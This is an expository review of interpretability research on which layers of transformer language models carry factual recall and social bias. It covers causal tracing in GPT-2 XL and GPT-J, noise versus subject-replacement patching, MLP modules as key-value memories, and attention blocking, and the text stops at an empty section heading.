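# Which layers of transformer language models carry factual recall and harmful bias

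## What it means to say that a layer holds a fact or a bias

A transformer language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes a probability for every word or word fragment that might come next. It does this in a series of layers. GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters that OpenAI released in 2019 and that much of the research on this subject uses, has 48 of them. Training adjusts the weights of all the layers together without assigning a function to any of them, so researchers have to work out afterwards whether different layers do different things, and what those are.

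Since about 2020, researchers have tried to find out which layers matter when a model recalls a fact, and which matter when it produces a stereotype or abusive text. They hope that a developer who knew the right layer could correct an outdated fact, or weaken a harmful association, by altering only a small part of the model. A localisation claim, such as "the middle layers store facts", is a claim that a fact, a bias or a behaviour depends mainly on particular layers, or on particular modules inside them. The meaning of such a claim depends a good deal on what the researcher measured.

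### One prompt, from text to prediction

Given the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of", the model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a learned vector for each one. It then keeps one running vector per token position and adds to it at every layer. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) describe the architecture this way in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* and call the running vector the residual stream, as is usual in the field.

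Each layer contains an attention module and an MLP module (also called the feed-forward network). The attention module moves information between positions through several heads working in parallel. In GPT-type models, each head gives a weight to the current position and every earlier one, forms a weighted sum of vectors computed from those positions, and adds the result to the current position's vector. The vector at "Space" therefore receives nothing from "Needle", while the vector at "of" can receive information from every token in the prompt. The MLP module works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a weight matrix to get a longer list of values, passes each value through a nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by a second matrix to return to the original length. The values in the longer list are the model's neurons.

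Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, write the whole step as

h(l) = h(l−1) + a(l) + m(l)

where h(l) is the residual stream at one position after layer l, a(l) is the output of that layer's attention module and m(l) the output of its MLP module. In GPT-2 the MLP module receives the attention module's output from the same layer as part of its input; in some other models, GPT-J among them, the two run side by side. Each module also normalises its input first, a detail the equation leaves out.

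After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the final position, here "of", by one more matrix to get a score for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. If the model predicts correctly, "Seattle" has the highest probability.

Every module only adds to the residual stream, so the final vector at a position is the starting vector plus the outputs of all the attention and MLP modules there. A module can contribute to "Seattle" directly through this sum, but its output is also part of the input to every module above it, so a layer can also have a large effect through what later layers do with its output. The residual stream after layer 20 contains the contributions of all the layers up to that point, so finding "Seattle" there does not show which layer supplied it.

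### Facts, biases and toxic text as measurements

Meng and colleagues write a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Space Needle, is in, Seattle), and test whether the model can supply the object when a prompt gives the subject and relation. For their main experiment they kept 1,000 prompts on which GPT-2 XL named the right object before any other capitalised word. Even on these prompts, the correct token had an average probability of only 27.0%. In this literature, "knowing" a fact means that the right token is the most probable one, even if its probability is far below 100%.

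The same paper introduced CounterFact, a dataset of 21,919 records that later studies have used widely. A typical record contains a true triple, a false object to replace the true one, two rephrasings of the prompt, and ten prompts about neighbouring subjects that share the original object. For the Eiffel Tower and Paris, a neighbour might be the Louvre. The extra prompts are included because the dataset is mainly meant to test weight edits, which are direct changes to stored weights. After an edit that places the Eiffel Tower in Rome, the model should still answer "Rome" when the prompt is reworded, and it should still place the Louvre in Paris.

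Researchers represent a fact as a triple, but a model processes it as a particular sentence. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) traced the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris under three wordings and found a different layer for each (16, 12 and 20). The direction of the statement also matters. Meng and colleagues found that changing "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" does not change "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle", which needs a separate edit.

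Measures of social bias compare two continuations. *StereoSet* (Nadeem, Bethke and Reddy, 2020) gives the model a context such as "Girls tend to be more ___ than boys" with the options "soft" (the stereotype), "determined" (the anti-stereotype) and "fish" (unrelated, to check that the model handles language at all). The stereotype score is the percentage of items on which the model gives the stereotype a higher probability than the anti-stereotype, and the ideal score is 50. The dataset has 16,995 items on gender, profession, race and religion. The team had only crowdworkers in the United States write them, because stereotypes differ between countries, and kept an item only if at least three of five other workers agreed on its labels. StereoSet measures only outputs and, as *Can We Locate and Prevent Stereotypes in LLMs?* (2026) points out, does not identify where in the model a preference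 arises.

Another common test uses professions and pronouns. In an example from *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020), the model assigns a probability of 3.1% to "he" and 22.4% to "she" after the prompt "The nurse said that". Bias is measured as the first probability divided by the second, which is 0.14 here and would be 1 for an unbiased model.

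To test whether a layer holds a fact, an experimenter can corrupt the subject's name, which lowers the probability of "Seattle", and measure how much of the lost probability the layer restores. The prompt "The nurse said that" has no right answer to restore, because "he" and "she" are both acceptable and the bias is in their relative probabilities. Vig and colleagues therefore compare it with a second prompt, in which "man" replaces "nurse". This raises the ratio of "he" to "she" from 0.14 to 13.1, and they measure which components carry the shift. Neither prompt produces a neutral ratio. A StereoSet score of 50 is also ambiguous, since a model can reach it by favoring the stereotype on half the items and disfavoring it on the other half. A layer that pushed some items toward the stereotype and others away from it could have a large effect on individual sentences but hardly any on the average.

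Measuring toxicity is even less like marking an answer right or wrong. Researchers have the model continue a prompt, then score the continuation with a classifier. *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020) supplied 100,000 prompts for these tests. For years the usual classifier was Perspective API, a service from Google's Jigsaw unit. *GLaM* (2021), which reports on a Google language model, treats the service's score as the probability that people would find a text rude, disrespectful or otherwise likely to make them leave a conversation. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (2026) disputes this, arguing that the scores do not correspond to any interpretable real-world quantity. It also argues that the service scores short texts without their context, and that Jigsaw retrained the underlying model without version numbers, so studies from different years may have used different versions of the model.

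Perspective API will shut down after 31 December 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization* (2026) still relied on it in February, but *Where Does Toxicity Live?* (2026) uses two safety classifiers, Llama-Guard-3-8B and PolyGuard-Qwen. These classify the prompt and response together as safe or unsafe and list the categories violated. The categories include self-harm and privacy violations, which can occur in polite text. The "toxicity layers" reported in older and newer papers may therefore relate to different kinds of content, because each depends on what the classifier flags.

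### Four meanings of "located"

The claim that layer 20 holds a fact about the Space Needle could mean that an observer can read the fact from the layer's activations, the values it computes while the model processes the prompt. It could also mean that the model's answer depends on those activations, or that the layer's weights store the association. Or it could mean only that altering the layer changes the answer. Papers often don't distinguish these meanings, and evidence for one may not establish the others.

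Researchers test whether a property, say the city, can be read from a layer's activations by training a small classifier, called a probe, to predict it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, stress that high probe accuracy shows only that the information is present. It may not show even that, because a flexible enough probe can succeed by picking up accidental patterns. The standard check is to train the same probe on random labels and see how much worse it does.

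Information can be readable from a vector even when the model cannot use it. For example, a probe might recover "Seattle" with perfect accuracy from the vector at the end of "Needle" after the last layer. To predict the word after "of", the model decodes only the vector at "of", and there are no further layers in which attention could move information there from "Needle". Replacing the "Needle" vector with zeros would therefore leave the probability of "Seattle" unchanged. The probe's finding would be correct, but we would learn nothing from it about how the model arrived at its answer.

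Showing that the output depends on an activation requires intervening on it. Activation patching copies an activation from one run of the model into another and measures the change in the output. Causal tracing, the best-known version for facts, garbles the subject with noise, then restores clean activations one place at a time. A successful restoration shows that one activation was enough to recover some of the answer in an otherwise damaged run. A knockout sets a module's output to zero or cuts an attention connection, to test whether the model can still produce the answer without it. If a knockout has no effect, the result is hard to interpret, because another part of the model may carry a copy of the information.

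Activation scores rank layers or neurons by a number computed from recorded activations, without intervening on the model. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods, describes ranking by magnitude as a way to pick candidates for later inspection. Gradient scores, which take less compute than causal tests, are often used as a first pass before them. A high score is a reason to test a layer, but it does not establish that the output depends on that layer.

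To say that a layer stores a fact is to make a claim about its weights, which activations alone cannot establish. The weights are the same for every prompt and token position, whereas an activation is specific to one position in one text. Transplanting the residual stream at layer 20 also transplants whatever the lower layers had written to it. Meng and colleagues therefore followed their tracing experiment with a second one, editing the weights of a single MLP module to insert a new fact. Such edits are the most direct evidence on storage that the field has, but they show only that a module *can* hold an association, not that it held the original one. Meng and colleagues conjecture that any of the middle MLP modules could store any fact equally well. If so, a successful edit to one of them does not show where the original fact was stored.

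The remaining claim, that changing a layer changes the behaviour, is weak on its own. Erasing the vector at the final position after almost any layer will make the model lose the fact about the Space Needle, along with most other things it could do with that prompt. The claim is more informative when the change affects that fact and little else, which CounterFact's neighbouring prompts test. The claim also does not follow from the others. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) cites a finding by Hase and others that the layer at which causal tracing locates a fact predicts almost nothing about where an edit will succeed. The relation may vary between models. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) examined two models that fill in masked tokens instead of writing from left to right. In one of them, LLaDA, the traced effect and the success of edits were closely correlated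 across layers (a rank correlation of 0.98). The paper still concludes that tracing does not by itself determine the best layers to edit, and it chooses them by measuring edit performance directly.

### Layer numbers and relative depth

Meng and colleagues found that restoring a single vector at the last subject token, the token that ends "Needle", had its largest average effect in GPT-2 XL at layer 15. They count from zero, so this is the sixteenth of 48 layers, a third of the way up. When they repeated the tracing in other models, including GPT-J and the 44-layer GPT-NeoX, the overall pattern looked similar but the peaks fell at different layers. The same layer number also corresponds to different depths, since layer 15 in the 28-layer GPT-J is 57% of the way up. A layer number from one model therefore doesn't transfer to another. Relative depth, the layer's position divided by the total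 number of layers, at least puts the results on a common scale. Mistaking a count from zero for a count from one shifts relative depth by about 2 percentage points in a 48-layer model and 8 in a 12-layer model.

Layers at the same fractional depth in two models may still play different roles. Meng and colleagues suggest that a shallower model may have to gather the subject's name in one or two layers, while a deeper model can spread this work over more. The precision of the measurement also depends on the number of layers. Restoring a single MLP module had a negligible effect in GPT-2 XL, so Meng and colleagues restored the modules in ten neighbouring layers at once, about a fifth of the model. The same window would cover more than a third of GPT-J, so the method could give an answer only about as precise as "the middle layers".

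## Restoring activations to find where facts are recalled

Much of the evidence for locating facts in particular layers comes from causal tracing, which Meng and colleagues introduced in 2022. The method corrupts a subject's name and then restores clean activations. In 2020, Vig and colleagues had applied the same kind of analysis, known in statistics as causal mediation analysis, to gender bias.

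### Three runs of the same prompt

In the clean run, the model processes "The Space Needle is in the city of" normally, and the experimenter saves the residual stream at every token position after every layer. GPT-2 XL has 48 layers and the prompt has nine tokens ("Needle" counts as two), so this produces 432 vectors.

In the corrupted run, the experimenter adds random noise to the embeddings, or starting vectors, of the subject's tokens. The noise is Gaussian, with mean zero and a standard deviation three times that of the embeddings in a sample of ordinary text. The words "is in the city of" keep their clean embeddings, so the model still has the information that a city should come next, but it has lost most of the information about the subject. Attention then carries the damage from the subject to every later position. Meng and colleagues repeated this run ten times per prompt, with fresh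 noise each time.

The third run starts with the same noise. The experimenter replaces the corrupted vector at one position and layer with the clean one saved earlier, then lets the model finish its computation without further changes. Every other vector at that layer is still corrupted, so if the probability of "Seattle" recovers, the one clean vector carried enough information to restore it. Repeating this for each position and layer gives a map of the prompt, with one measurement for each of the 432 vectors.

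Two differences summarise the runs. The total effect (TE) is the probability that the noise removes, and the indirect effect (IE) is the probability that one restored state brings back:

TE = P(clean) − P(corrupted)

IE = P(restored) − P(corrupted)

Here P is the probability of the correct object in each run. The term "indirect effect" comes from mediation analysis. Noise on the subject changes the output through many intermediate states, and the indirect effect measures the part of that change that passes through one of them. Dividing IE by TE gives the share of the lost probability that restoring the state recovers.

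*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which "Seattle" has a probability of 0.923 in the clean run and 0.001 in the corrupted run, so the total effect is 0.922. Suppose restoring one vector at the end of "Needle" raised the probability to 0.47 (an invented figure). The indirect effect would be 0.47 − 0.001 = 0.469, and the share recovered would be 0.469 / 0.922 ≈ 0.51.

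Many vectors lie along the same route from subject to answer, and each can recover a large share when restored by itself. The shares on a map can therefore add up to far more than 1, and a share of one half does not mean that the vector holds half of the fact. For example, restoring the vector at "of" after the last layer recovers a share of exactly 1, because the model computes its prediction from that vector alone.

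### Two sites in GPT-2 XL

On the 1,000 prompts that Meng and colleagues used, noise lowered the average probability of the right token from 27.0% to about 8.5%, and they report an average total effect of 18.6 percentage points. At the last subject token, restoring the single residual-stream vector at layer 15 brought back 8.7 points on average, almost half of what the noise had removed. (An appendix to the paper puts the restored probability at this layer at 15.0%, which would make the effect only about 6.5 points. The two figures don't agree.)

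The average map has two regions with strong effects. The late site is in the last layers at the final token of the prompt, where a strong effect is unavoidable because the model is about to decode its answer there. The early site, in the middle layers at the last subject token, was the new finding. Since attention never reaches later positions, the vector at the end of "Needle" can't depend on whether the rest of the prompt is about the building's city, architect or height. If that vector carries "Seattle", it presumably also carries other things the model associates with the Space Needle.

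To find out which modules supply this information, Meng and colleagues restored the outputs of MLP and attention modules separately, ten neighbouring layers at a time. At the early site, the average effect of restoring MLP outputs peaked at 6.6 points, in a window centred on layer 17, compared with a peak of 1.6 points for attention outputs at the same token. Attention mattered more at the final token of the prompt, where restoring its outputs in a window centred on layer 32 raised the average probability to 16.5%, about 8 points above the corrupted run.

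Individual facts vary a good deal around these averages. When Meng and colleagues picked the most effective window of MLP modules separately for each text, the restored probability averaged 23.6%, close to the original 27.0%. It averaged 15.0% at the best fixed location for all 1,000 facts. Some of this gap is a selection effect, since the highest of several hundred measurements will be high partly by chance, but some of it reflects facts whose strongest effects are elsewhere. The decisive token also varies. It was "Windows", at the start of the name, for the maker of Windows Media Player, "Mitsubishi" for the headquarters of Mitsubishi Electric, and mainly "Madame" for the place where Madame de Montesson died. In one low-confidence case, no token of the subject's name stood out, and the model seemed to guess from the word "performing" in the prompt that a musician played the piano.

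Hase and colleagues measured the same kind of variation across the 28 layers of GPT-J. For many of the 652 facts they tested, the MLP effect peaked in layers 1–3 or 16–20, outside the early-to-middle range where the average effect is strongest. Averages can show that middle layers matter more often than others, but they are a poor guide to where any one fact is located.

A simple mean of indirect effects also gives more weight to facts the model predicts with high probability. A fact with a clean probability of 92% can contribute up to 92 points, while one at 5% can contribute at most 5. Hase and colleagues avoided this by using the share recovered, which puts all facts on the same scale.

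### Freezing the MLP modules

A strong effect at layer 15 does not show what the model does with the restored vector. The vector might already contain the city in a form that attention can copy, or later MLP modules might have to process it first. Meng and colleagues devised a severing test to distinguish between these possibilities.

They saved the MLP outputs at the last subject token from the corrupted run. Then they restored a clean residual-stream vector at that token, as before, but held every later MLP output there at its saved, corrupted value. The clean vector could still influence the answer through the residual stream and attention, but not through the MLP modules at that position. If the recovery depended on what those modules would have computed from clean input, the indirect effect disappears; otherwise it survives.

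In GPT-2 XL, clean vectors from the lowest layers lost their effect when the MLP modules were severed, while vectors from higher layers kept most of theirs. Severing attention modules in the same way produced no such transition. This suggests that a clean vector from a low layer identifies the subject well enough for MLP modules in the middle layers to process it, and that most of this processing is done by the higher layers. The test shows, as restoration alone cannot, that the recovery from low layers depends on MLP computation and does not merely pass through the same token.

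The absence of an effect for attention is less certain. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) repeated both tests on newer models in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* In the Qwen-based models, unlike in GPT-2 XL, early attention modules had the larger restoration effects. However, severing those modules barely reduced the effect. Choe and colleagues concluded that severing does not suppress attention strongly enough to measure its contribution. Alternatively, a module's clean output may be enough to restore an answer without being necessary for it. Either way, a null result from severing attention is weak evidence by itself. For GPT-2 XL there is some further support, because restoring attention at the early site also had little effect.

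### The localised factual association hypothesis

From these results, Meng and colleagues hypothesised that the model recalls a fact in two steps. As the model processes the last subject token, MLP modules in the middle layers receive a vector that encodes the subject and add memorised properties of the subject to the residual stream, where they accumulate. Attention in higher layers then copies this information to the end of the prompt, where the model predicts the next word.

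The hypothesis therefore places factual recall in a type of module, a range of layers and a token position, each supported by different evidence. The severing test and the comparison between MLP and attention effects support the type of module. The layer range comes from where the peaks fall, and the token position from the early site on the average map. An objection to one of these may not apply to the others, but later work has questioned all three, mostly by changing how the experimenter damages the prompt and measures the recovery.

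### Noise or a different subject

Meng and colleagues tried several kinds of corruption themselves. Noise with only one standard deviation lowered the probability of the correct answer too little for tracing. Uniform noise, and Gaussian noise matched to the mean and covariance of real embeddings, had smaller total effects than the standard method, but large enough for tracing. To check whether the last subject token stood out only because it was the last one corrupted, they also corrupted the token after it, and the last subject token still stood out.

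However, all of these variants use noise, and embeddings with that much noise don't occur in normal use. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, compared adding Gaussian noise with replacing the subject with another real one. They built 145 pairs of prompts, each pair having the same number of tokens but different answers, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" and "Kinkakuji Temple is in the city of". The model runs on the Kinkakuji prompt, and the experimenter copies in activations from the Eiffel Tower prompt to see whether the answer moves from Kyoto towards Paris.

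Adding noise to the subject in GPT-2 XL produced the familiar peak for MLP modules at the last subject token, around layer 16, but the peak was barely visible when the subject was replaced instead. Across window sizes, the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with replacement. Zhang and Nanda suspected that noise puts the model into states that never occurred in training, so its usual mechanisms stop working properly.

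Zhang and Nanda's direct evidence for this comes from a different task in a smaller model, GPT-2 small. Given "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", the model should answer "Mary", and a few attention heads copy the name they attend to. On clean prompts, these heads gave "Mary" an average attention weight of 0.58. Noise on the second "John" left them divided between the two names (0.26 and 0.21). That split could be a sensible response to an unreadable word, but a second result is harder to explain this way. Zhang and Nanda restored the clean output of an earlier group of heads that guides the name-copying ones. After a name replacement, this brought the model to 1.04 on a scale where 1 is full recovery, but after noise it reached only 0.49, so something else in the model was still disrupted.

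Zhang and Nanda do not claim that the noise results are illusory, and noise does not always exaggerate peaks. On addition and subtraction problems in GPT-J, replacing the numbers gave peaks up to four times sharper than noise did. The two procedures also test for different information. Noise removes most of the model's information about the subject, including that it is a landmark. Swapping one landmark for another keeps the category, so restoration can only recover what distinguishes the Eiffel Tower from Kinkakuji. A module that contributed "this is a famous building" could therefore help restore the answer under noise but have no effect under replacement. For a claim about where a model recalls *Paris*, the replacement test seems more relevant, and it gives the weaker peak.

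Neither procedure can reveal components that handle only the rest of the sentence. If a module uses "is in the city of" to determine that the answer should be a city, it does so equally well in the clean and corrupted runs, so restoring its output does not help recover the answer. Zhang and Nanda saw this in the task with names, where corrupting the second "John" missed most of the heads known to copy names. Corrupting the first "John" and "Mary" instead revealed those heads under almost every version of the method. Causal tracing with a corrupted subject therefore shows where information about the subject matters, but mapping the whole process of answering would require other corruptions too.

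The right amount of noise also varies. Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025), in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, traced facts about capital cities in several languages and noted that more noise can be needed in languages where the model is more confident. Before comparing the traces, they checked that the noise had pushed the probability of every answer below a set threshold. Without such a check, a weak trace could simply mean that the noise had removed little information from the prompt.

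### Probabilities and scores

Causal tracing measures changes in probability. An alternative is the logit difference, which is the score the model gives the right answer before the softmax function, minus the score it gives a chosen wrong one. The two measures can rank the same components differently because softmax is not linear. If only two answers were possible, raising the logit difference from −6 to −3 would raise the probability of the right one from 0.2% to 4.7%, while raising it from −3 to 0 would raise the probability from 4.7% to 50%. A state that causes the second rise therefore scores much higher on probability than one that causes the first, although both score the same on logit difference.

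This affects the claim about the last subject token. Zhang and Nanda added up the MLP effects over all layers of GPT-2 XL and compared the total for the last subject token with the total for the tokens in the middle of the subject's name.

| How the prompt was damaged | Ratio measured in probability | Ratio measured in logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |
| Replaced subject | 4.33 | 1.22 |

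A ratio above 1 means that the last subject token had a larger effect than the middle tokens. This was true in three of the four cases, but the middle tokens had the larger effect with noise and the logit difference. The last token's special role therefore depends partly on the choice of measure. Meng and colleagues' own checks could not have shown this because they were all based on probability.

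Measuring probability can also miss components that push against the right answer. Restoring one of these should make the answer less likely, but in the Space Needle example the corrupted probability is already 0.001, so it can fall by no more than 0.001. Zhang and Nanda recommend the logit difference for this reason. *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models* (2026) uses it to trace models whose layers contain many alternative MLP modules, only a few of which process any one token. For "Virginia State Route 33 is located in", it subtracts the score of "Milan" from the score of "Virginia". Because Milan is also a place name, a module that raised the scores of all place names equally would leave the difference unchanged.

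### How many layers to restore at once

The 6.6-point effect of MLP modules comes from restoring ten of them together, and it is tempting to read it as ten small effects added up. Zhang and Nanda tested that reading in GPT-2 XL by restoring the modules one at a time and summing the effects over the same windows. If the modules acted independently, the sums would match the joint results. The joint peaks were higher: 1.40 times the sum for windows of three layers, 1.75 times for five and 1.59 times for ten. With single modules, only a weak peak was left at layer 15. (They set aside the large effects in the first three layers, because the MLP module in layer 0 strongly affects GPT-2's output whatever the task.)

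They offer two explanations. Restoring a whole window stops corrupted information from re-entering between its layers, which restoring a single layer cannot do. The modules might also perform a computation together that none of them could perform alone. The second explanation would be a finding about the model, while the first is a by-product of the procedure, and the size of the joint effect does not distinguish between them. In both cases the result applies to the window as a whole and does not support a statement such as "the MLP module in layer 17 recalls the fact".

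Wide windows can also shift a peak because, as Hase and colleagues describe, the window is cut short near the ends of the model. In GPT-J, with a window of ten, the effect plotted at layer 1 comes from restoring layers 1 to 5, while the effect at layer 5 comes from restoring layers 1 to 10. Layer 5 will usually look more important because twice as many modules are restored. As Hase and colleagues narrowed the window, the peaks for individual facts moved outwards, towards the first and last layers. Some of the apparent concentration in the middle of a 28-layer model is therefore an artefact. This can't explain the peak in GPT-2 XL, because a ten-layer window centred on layer 17 of 48 is well clear of both ends.

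Researchers still use wide windows because restoring a single module often has little effect. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* kept the ten-layer window in 2026 because restoring one module could not recover the prediction. Researchers can instead restore the full residual stream, which needs no window and gave the 8.7-point effect at layer 15. This method identifies a specific layer but combines the effects of all the modules, while a window separates the types of module but cannot distinguish neighboring layers.

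*KnowledgeDebugger* traced one fact under several wordings and got a different layer each time. It concludes that the results tend to converge on a region, but that the method may be unsuitable for finding a single layer. The weak single-module peaks in GPT-2 XL are consistent with this.

### Activations that carry a fact and weights that store it

All three runs use the same weights, so a trace can show that a vector carries information the answer depends on, but not where that information came from.

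Suppose that an MLP module in layer 8 supplied all of the model's information about the Space Needle's location. The vector at the end of "Needle" would then carry "Seattle" from layer 8 upwards, and restoring it at layer 10 or 15 would work just as well. The effect would fade only at layers after attention heads had copied the city to the end of the prompt. Restoring the vector at very low layers would also do little, because it would contain little besides the last piece of the name, and the rest of the name would still be noise. We would therefore expect a peak in the middle even if the layer at the peak added nothing. Restoring MLP outputs separately and severing them narrow the possibilities, because both test what the modules add to the vector and not just what it already contains.

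They don't show what the contribution is, however. The middle MLP modules might retrieve "Seattle", or they might combine "Space" and "Needle" into a representation of one particular tower, with the city retrieved elsewhere, for example by attention at the end of the prompt. In the second case, a clean vector from a low layer would still have an effect only through the MLP modules, so the severing test would give the same result. By using the word "recall", the hypothesis assumes the first account.

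Hase and colleagues compared tracing with the weight edits that Meng and colleagues used to test storage. They argue that tracing shows where representations carry factual information as the model runs, but that the best place to change a fact may be somewhere else. They suggest this is because many layers could store a given fact, and some of them happen to do so.

That sounds close to Meng and colleagues' conjecture that the middle MLP modules are interchangeable, but Hase and colleagues disagree with them about how plausible the conjecture is. Meng and colleagues cite a 2021 study of the language model BERT by Zhao and others as evidence that layers can change places with little effect on behaviour. Hase and colleagues cite the same study as evidence that layers cannot be swapped arbitrarily without greatly damaging the model, and say that this would make their own explanation surprising.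 Causal tracing cannot resolve the disagreement, because it measures which layers carry a fact in the trained model, not which layers could have held it. It also does not show whether the middle layers add a city to the vector at "Needle" or only a clearer identity. That depends on what the vector contains at each layer and which attention connections later draw on it.

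## Blocking pathways and reading intermediate states during factual recall

Causal tracing shows the layers and tokens at which a clean vector can restore an answer, but not the order in which they contribute. To find the order, researchers have blocked the connections that carry information from one token to another, a few layers at a time, and decoded the intermediate vectors into words. Much of this work starts from an earlier proposal about what the weights of an MLP module do.

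### MLP modules as key-value memories

Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, wrote the MLP module, without its bias terms, as

MLP(x) = f(x · Kᵀ) · V

Here x is the vector entering the module, f is the nonlinear function, and K and V are the two weight matrices. Each row of K is a key, and the matching row of V is its value. The product x · Kᵀ measures how well x matches each key, and f converts these scores into one coefficient per neuron (m₁, m₂ and so on). The output is the weighted sum m₁v₁ + m₂v₂ + …, so a value contributes strongly when x matches its key. In the paper's illustration, one key responds to text that describes a period of time and ends with "a", and its value makes "while" more likely as the next word.

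This equation is true of any MLP module, even an untrained one. Whether "memory" is a good name depends on what the keys respond to and what the values contain. Geva and colleagues examined a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text, with 4,096 keys in each layer. They sampled ten keys per layer and, for each key, found the 25 sentence openings in the training data that activated it most. Graduate students looked for patterns that at least three of the 25 shared. They found at least one pattern for every key, and the patterns covered 65–80% of the openings. In layers 1–9 most patterns were superficial (one key in layer 1 responded to text ending in "substitutes"), while layers 10–16 had more patterns based on topic, such as television shows.

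To interpret the values, the team multiplied each one by the matrix that the model uses to score words after its last layer. They then checked whether the value's top word was the word that actually followed the opening that best matched the key. In layers 1–10, the two almost never matched. From layer 11, the match rate climbed to 3.5%, far above the 0.0004% for a random word.

Single neurons also rarely determined the output. A typical text activated between 10% and 50% of the neurons in a layer, and in at least 68% of cases the module's top word was not the top word of any of its values. If such a module stores a fact, the fact is probably spread over many neurons.

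The study described how an MLP module could store a fact such as the location of the Space Needle, with keys that match the subject and values that add its properties. It didn't test such facts or intervene on the model. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses the same equation and describes knowledge retrieval as one interpretation of the module.

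### Cutting the connections to the last token

Information about the subject can reach the prompt's final token only through attention. In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) used this to find the layers where the transfer happens. An attention head computes its weights by applying a softmax to a score for each token, so setting a score to minus infinity makes that token's weight exactly zero. With the prompt "Beats Music is owned by", an experimenter can block attention from "by" to "Beats" and "Music" in certain layers and leave the rest of the computation running. If the probability of "Apple" falls, the prediction depended on information that "by" received from those tokens in those layers.

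The team blocked the final token's attention to earlier tokens, across all heads in windows of nine layers in GPT-2 XL and five in GPT-J. They used about 1,200 CounterFact prompts per model that the model had answered correctly. Blocking attention to the subject's tokens in the middle to upper layers reduced the probability of the answer by up to 60% in relative terms (for example, from 0.5 to 0.2). Blocking attention to the other tokens, which express the relation, reduced it by 35–45%, with the largest drop in earlier layers. The final token therefore receives the relation before the subject. This order also held when the relation came first in the sentence, although the effect of blocking the relation was then spread over more layers.

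The size of the drops is less reliable than their order. In GPT-type models, cutting off the first token of a prompt damages the prediction whatever that token is, and in many of these prompts the subject comes first. When Geva and colleagues left the first token connected, the separate peaks remained, but the largest drop from blocking the subject shrank from 60% to 40%. In layers 5–20 of GPT-J, the drop from blocking the relation shrank from about 20% to less than 5%.

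Another test, which adds no noise to the prompt, supports the special role of the last subject token. The team blocked every subject token but one in GPT-2 XL. The prediction's probability typically fell by 50–100% when the last subject token was among those blocked, but the prediction usually stayed the same when that token was the one left connected.

Geva and colleagues proposed from these and further experiments that recall has three steps. Early MLP modules enrich the vector at the last subject token with many properties of the subject. Information about the relation then moves to the final token. Last, attention in the upper layers uses the relation to extract the right property from the subject's vector.

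### Decoding the subject's vector

The evidence for enrichment comes from the logit lens, a method that applies the model's last decoding step to a vector from an intermediate layer, as if no layers remained. At layer 40 of GPT-2 XL, the vector at the end of "Iron Man" gives high scores to "Marvel", "Ultron", "Avenger" and "Stark".

To measure this across subjects, Geva and colleagues collected the less common tokens from Wikipedia paragraphs about each one, with an average of more than 1,000 tokens per subject. They defined the attributes rate as the share of the vector's 50 top-scoring tokens that appear in this set. At the last subject token, the rate rose through the layers to nearly 50%. The average of the subject's starting vectors had a rate of 4.1% in GPT-2 XL and 11.5% in GPT-J, so the layers must add most of the associations.

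Geva and colleagues then set the outputs of ten consecutive modules at the last subject token to zero. Removing early MLP modules reduced the attributes rate at layer 40 of GPT-2 XL by about 88%, while removing attention modules reduced it by less than 30%. They conclude that early MLP modules store factual associations, as well as the middle ones that Meng and colleagues had emphasised. This conclusion may be too strong, because the rate would also fall sharply if the early modules only identified the subject and later ones retrieved its attributes.

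The attributes rate also counts words associated with the subject, whether or not they are true of it. For Sukarno, Indonesia's first president, the top tokens include "Indonesia" and "Jakarta" but also "Thailand" and "Bangkok". The logit lens is approximate, particularly in early layers, where vectors may encode information in a form unsuited to the last decoding step.

### Extraction by attention

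The enriched vector contains many properties, only one of which answers the prompt. To find where the model selects it, Geva and colleagues decoded the output of each attention module at the final token and checked whether its top token was the model's eventual answer. This was true in at least one layer for 68.2% of prompts in GPT-2 XL and 76.7% in GPT-J, compared with 31.3% and 41.0% for MLP modules. Blocking the subject's tokens reduced the attention figure in GPT-2 XL to 30.2%.

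Extraction also depended on enrichment. When the team gave the attention modules subject vectors saved from earlier layers, as though enrichment had stopped there, the extraction rate in GPT-2 XL fell by up to half. Doing the same with the vectors of other tokens had a weaker effect.

Attention does more here than copy the top item in the subject's vector. In the cases where an attention module produced the answer, that answer ranked about 1,000th on average among the roughly 50,000 tokens when the team decoded the subject's vector. The module raised it to first place. (An average can hide many cases in which the answer was already near the top.)

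Some of the knowledge needed for extraction may be in the attention weights. For 30.2% of the extractions in GPT-2 XL and 39.3% in GPT-J, at least one head's weights, applied directly to the starting vector of one of the subject's tokens, ranked the answer among the top ten. One head in layer 37 of GPT-2 XL links "iPod" to "Apple" in this way. The mappings in that model were spread over 150 heads, mostly in layers 24–45. This test is an approximation, because heads in the running model receive vectors that many layers have already changed. The result still counts against the view that a fact is stored only in MLP modules, and it means that the fact may not be stored in a single layer, even for one prompt.

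### A search for simple parts in the early layers

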